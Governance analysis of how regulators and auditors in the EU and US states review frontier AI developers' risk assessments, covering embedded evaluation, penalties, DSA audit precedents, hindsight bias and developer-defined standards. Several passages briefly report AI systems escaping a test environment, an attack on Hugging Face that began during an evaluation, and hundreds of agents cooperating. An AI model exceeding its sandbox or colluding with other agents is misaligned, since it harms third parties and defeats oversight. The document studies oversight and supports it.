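| Question | What can the model do, and what does it tend to do? | Did the developer have good grounds for its conclusions? |
| Material | The model, its tools and a set of tasks | Risk registers, search records, minutes and interviews |
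| Possible finding | The model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks | The team rejected three risks without recording any evidence |
| Main weakness | Misses risks that nobody asked the evaluator to test | Can approve a poor conclusion if the paperwork is good |

The Code requires the first kind of review before release, with the exceptions above. It mentions external assurance only with the qualifier "as appropriate", so a developer may never have an outside auditor examine how it chose which risks to assess.

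Embedded evaluation would combine the two jobs. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes it as giving independent evaluators extended, employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents. Such an evaluator could notice that engineers keep talking about a problem missing from the risk register.

The AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. Its questions include how an evaluator could expand the scope of an evaluation while it is under way, who would resolve disputes about this, and when a developer could redact or delay the findings. The question about scope matters most for emerging risks, because an evaluator who discovers an unexpected danger needs the right to investigate it, even if the contract covers only cyberattacks.

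### American audits and penalties

California's SB 53 does not require an audit. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Four kinds of failure count:

- not publishing or submitting a document that complies with the Act
- making a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits
- not reporting an incident
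- not following its own framework.

A poor assessment is a violation only if it falls under one of the four listed, so the attorney general can enforce little against a developer whose framework promises very little. The penalty is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though a developer that commits many violations could owe several. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

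In the yearly audit under Illinois's SB 315, an independent auditor can check that the developer has published a framework, that the framework covers the required subjects, and that employees follow it. Because the law has a fixed list of risks, the auditor can also notice if the framework omits one, such as biological weapons or loss of control. But the audit only checks compliance with the law, which does not require developers to consider mass manipulation of voters, so a developer that never considered that risk could still pass.

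Two California bills from 2025, as written that year, would have set requirements for reviewers. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. To be designated, a body would have needed a plan for dealing with certain high-impact risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would have published information about them and accepted reports of misconduct.

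| Law or bill | Who reviews the developer | Standard for judging whether the list of risks is complete |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The attorney general, after a suspected violation | The closed legal definition and the developer's own framework |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | An independent auditor, every year | The same definition and framework |
| SB 813 (California, 2025 version) | A private certifying body | The listed high-impact risks and the body's own plan |
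| AB 1405 (California, 2025 version) | Registered auditors | None, because it regulates auditors rather than assessments |

SB 813 came closest to an outside standard, because the certifying body rather than the developer would have written the plan. But several such bodies might have competed for customers by requiring less of them. A register like the one in AB 1405 can help a developer avoid an auditor with a record of misconduct, but even an honest auditor needs a standard to judge the assessment against.

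California cannot easily rely on such reviews yet. Ziosi and her co-authors support the state's "trust but verify" approach, but conclude that the state needs to strengthen the organisations that carry out evaluations and assessments.

### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has experience auditing this kind of assessment. Under its Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must "diligently" identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services. They must do this every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. An independent auditor must check each platform at least once a year, at the platform's expense.

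"Diligently" describes the effort rather than the result, so an auditor does not have to prove that the platform found every risk. A supplementary regulation requires auditors to examine, among other things, how the platform identified its risks, which sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. An auditor of a frontier AI developer could ask much the same questions.

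The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. The auditors' conclusions on risk assessment varied between platforms. The law lets an auditor decline to give an opinion if it explains why, and some did so where the Commission was already investigating the platform. This was understandable, but readers learned least about the assessments that had raised the most concern.

Critics object that there were few agreed standards, so auditors often relied on the platforms' own benchmarks and definitions. If a platform defines "diligently" itself, an auditor can confirm that it met the definition without checking whether the definition was any good. The platform also chooses and pays its auditor. *Taming the Few* (2021), by the Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, had warned that this arrangement could make auditors too sympathetic to the companies they audit. The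 Digital Services Act restricts what other services an auditor can sell to the platform, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The Commission's own cases have tested risk assessments more severely:

- In April 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and in August the Commission made that commitment binding.
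- In July 2025, it reached a preliminary finding that the shopping platform Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products poorly. Temu had relied on general information about the industry rather than on details of its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases suggested that customers were very likely to come across unsafe goods.
- In February 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from its addictive design. The company had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night.

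In the first case, a missing assessment was enough for the Commission, and in the other two it could point to evidence that the company had overlooked. It did not need a complete list of risks in any of the three. The third case resembles the example of emotional dependence on a chatbot. A developer that has data on how long people talk to its model late at night but does not look at it would be in much the same position as TikTok.

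The Temu precedent has limits, because the Commission could buy toys from Temu and examine them, but it cannot examine a harm that has never occurred. It can still run its own evaluations under Article 92, roughly the equivalent of a test purchase, to see whether they reveal a danger that the developer said was absent.

### Judging a decision without hindsight

Reviews after an incident can be unfair, because people who know that something happened struggle to judge how likely it seemed beforehand. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent. Both groups had the same information about the earlier risk. Telling people about the bias and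 asking them to avoid it made no significant difference.

Warning reviewers is therefore not enough, and controlling what they see works better. The AI Office could set a cut-off date for each decision and give its experts only the evidence that existed by then. It could also include decisions that turned out well, and not tell the experts which ones led to harm. Hiding the outcome would be difficult for a famous incident, because the experts would recognise it, but quite practical for a lesser-known one.

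The cut-off date for evidence depends on which decision is under review. The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI evaluation on 9 July 2026, according to Hardwareluxx. A reviewer judging how OpenAI prepared for that evaluation can use the company's own 2024 report of a model that had gone beyond its test environment, but not what METR discovered in August about hundreds of cooperating agents. METR's findings would count in a review of a decision to run a similar test in September.

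A single missed risk is also weak evidence of a bad process. Suppose a developer rejects 30 candidate risks, correctly judging that each has a 1% chance of causing harm. If the risks are independent, there is still about a 26% chance that at least one will cause harm. A reviewer who looks only at that one will probably think the developer careless, so it is fairer to review all 30 decisions and the reasons for them.

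All this depends on records made at the time of the decision. An explanation written after an incident may be sincere, but the people writing it know the outcome too, and they have reason to present the company's decision favourably. A record should give the date, the evidence, the estimated probability and any disagreement. If one member of the team wanted to keep the risk on the list, the record should explain why the others did not. The Code allows developers to compile records on request, which covers bringing existing documents together. Writing those documents only when the AI Office asked would defeat the purpose of Measure 10.1.

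A company cannot quietly change an assessment after an incident if it has already sent a copy to the AI Office. A candid record can help someone who sues the company, particularly if it shows that managers ignored a serious warning, but a careful developer needs the same record for its defence.

### Who defines a good assessment

A regulator with full access to a company's records may still be checking them against the company's own standards. This is the main criticism of the present system in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), which argues that providers still decide much of what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when they can stop testing. These decisions are partly value judgements, but a report can make them look like technical facts.

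One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it is more likely to exaggerate a danger than to miss one. Another developer could count refusals as failures. If each developer's model completed 30 of 100 tasks and refused another 20, OpenAI would report a score of 50% and the other developer would report 30%. A regulator that compared only the scores would think the first model considerably more dangerous.

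The same problem affects the list of risks. A company that defines "significant" impact narrowly can still show that it applied its definition consistently. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises raises a related concern about facts and calls for the capacity to verify evaluation results as well as compute.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers have to make such choices. For risk identification, one such choice might be how to decide that a harm is specific to advanced capabilities. Each developer would disclose what it chose and why, and the AI Office could then see which companies regularly differ from the rest. She does not want the regulator to impose fixed safety standards, which she thinks would be unrealistic when the technology changes so fast.

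One reply to the criticism is that the Code limits developers' discretion. It names four compulsory risks, sets a minimum standard for evaluations and requires signatories to follow the AI Office's guidance when interpreting the Code. The AI Office can also use its own tests and thresholds in an evaluation under Article 92. It has begun to define who counts as a qualified evaluator, although that work is provisional.

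Developers can add that they know their models best, and that an error in an official definition would affect every developer. If the AI Office had written a fixed list of loss-of-control scenarios in 2025, it might well have left out large groups of agents, as the developers apparently did. If companies use different definitions, one might notice a risk that the others missed.

These replies are stronger for the four named risks than for emerging ones. For cyberattacks, a regulator can compare tiers and repeat tests. For a risk that only one developer has considered, or that none has, it may be able to do neither. Disclosure of the kind that Martino Lena proposes would let outsiders challenge developers' reasons for rejecting risks they had considered. The AI Office would still need to do some of its own searching for risks that developers never considered.
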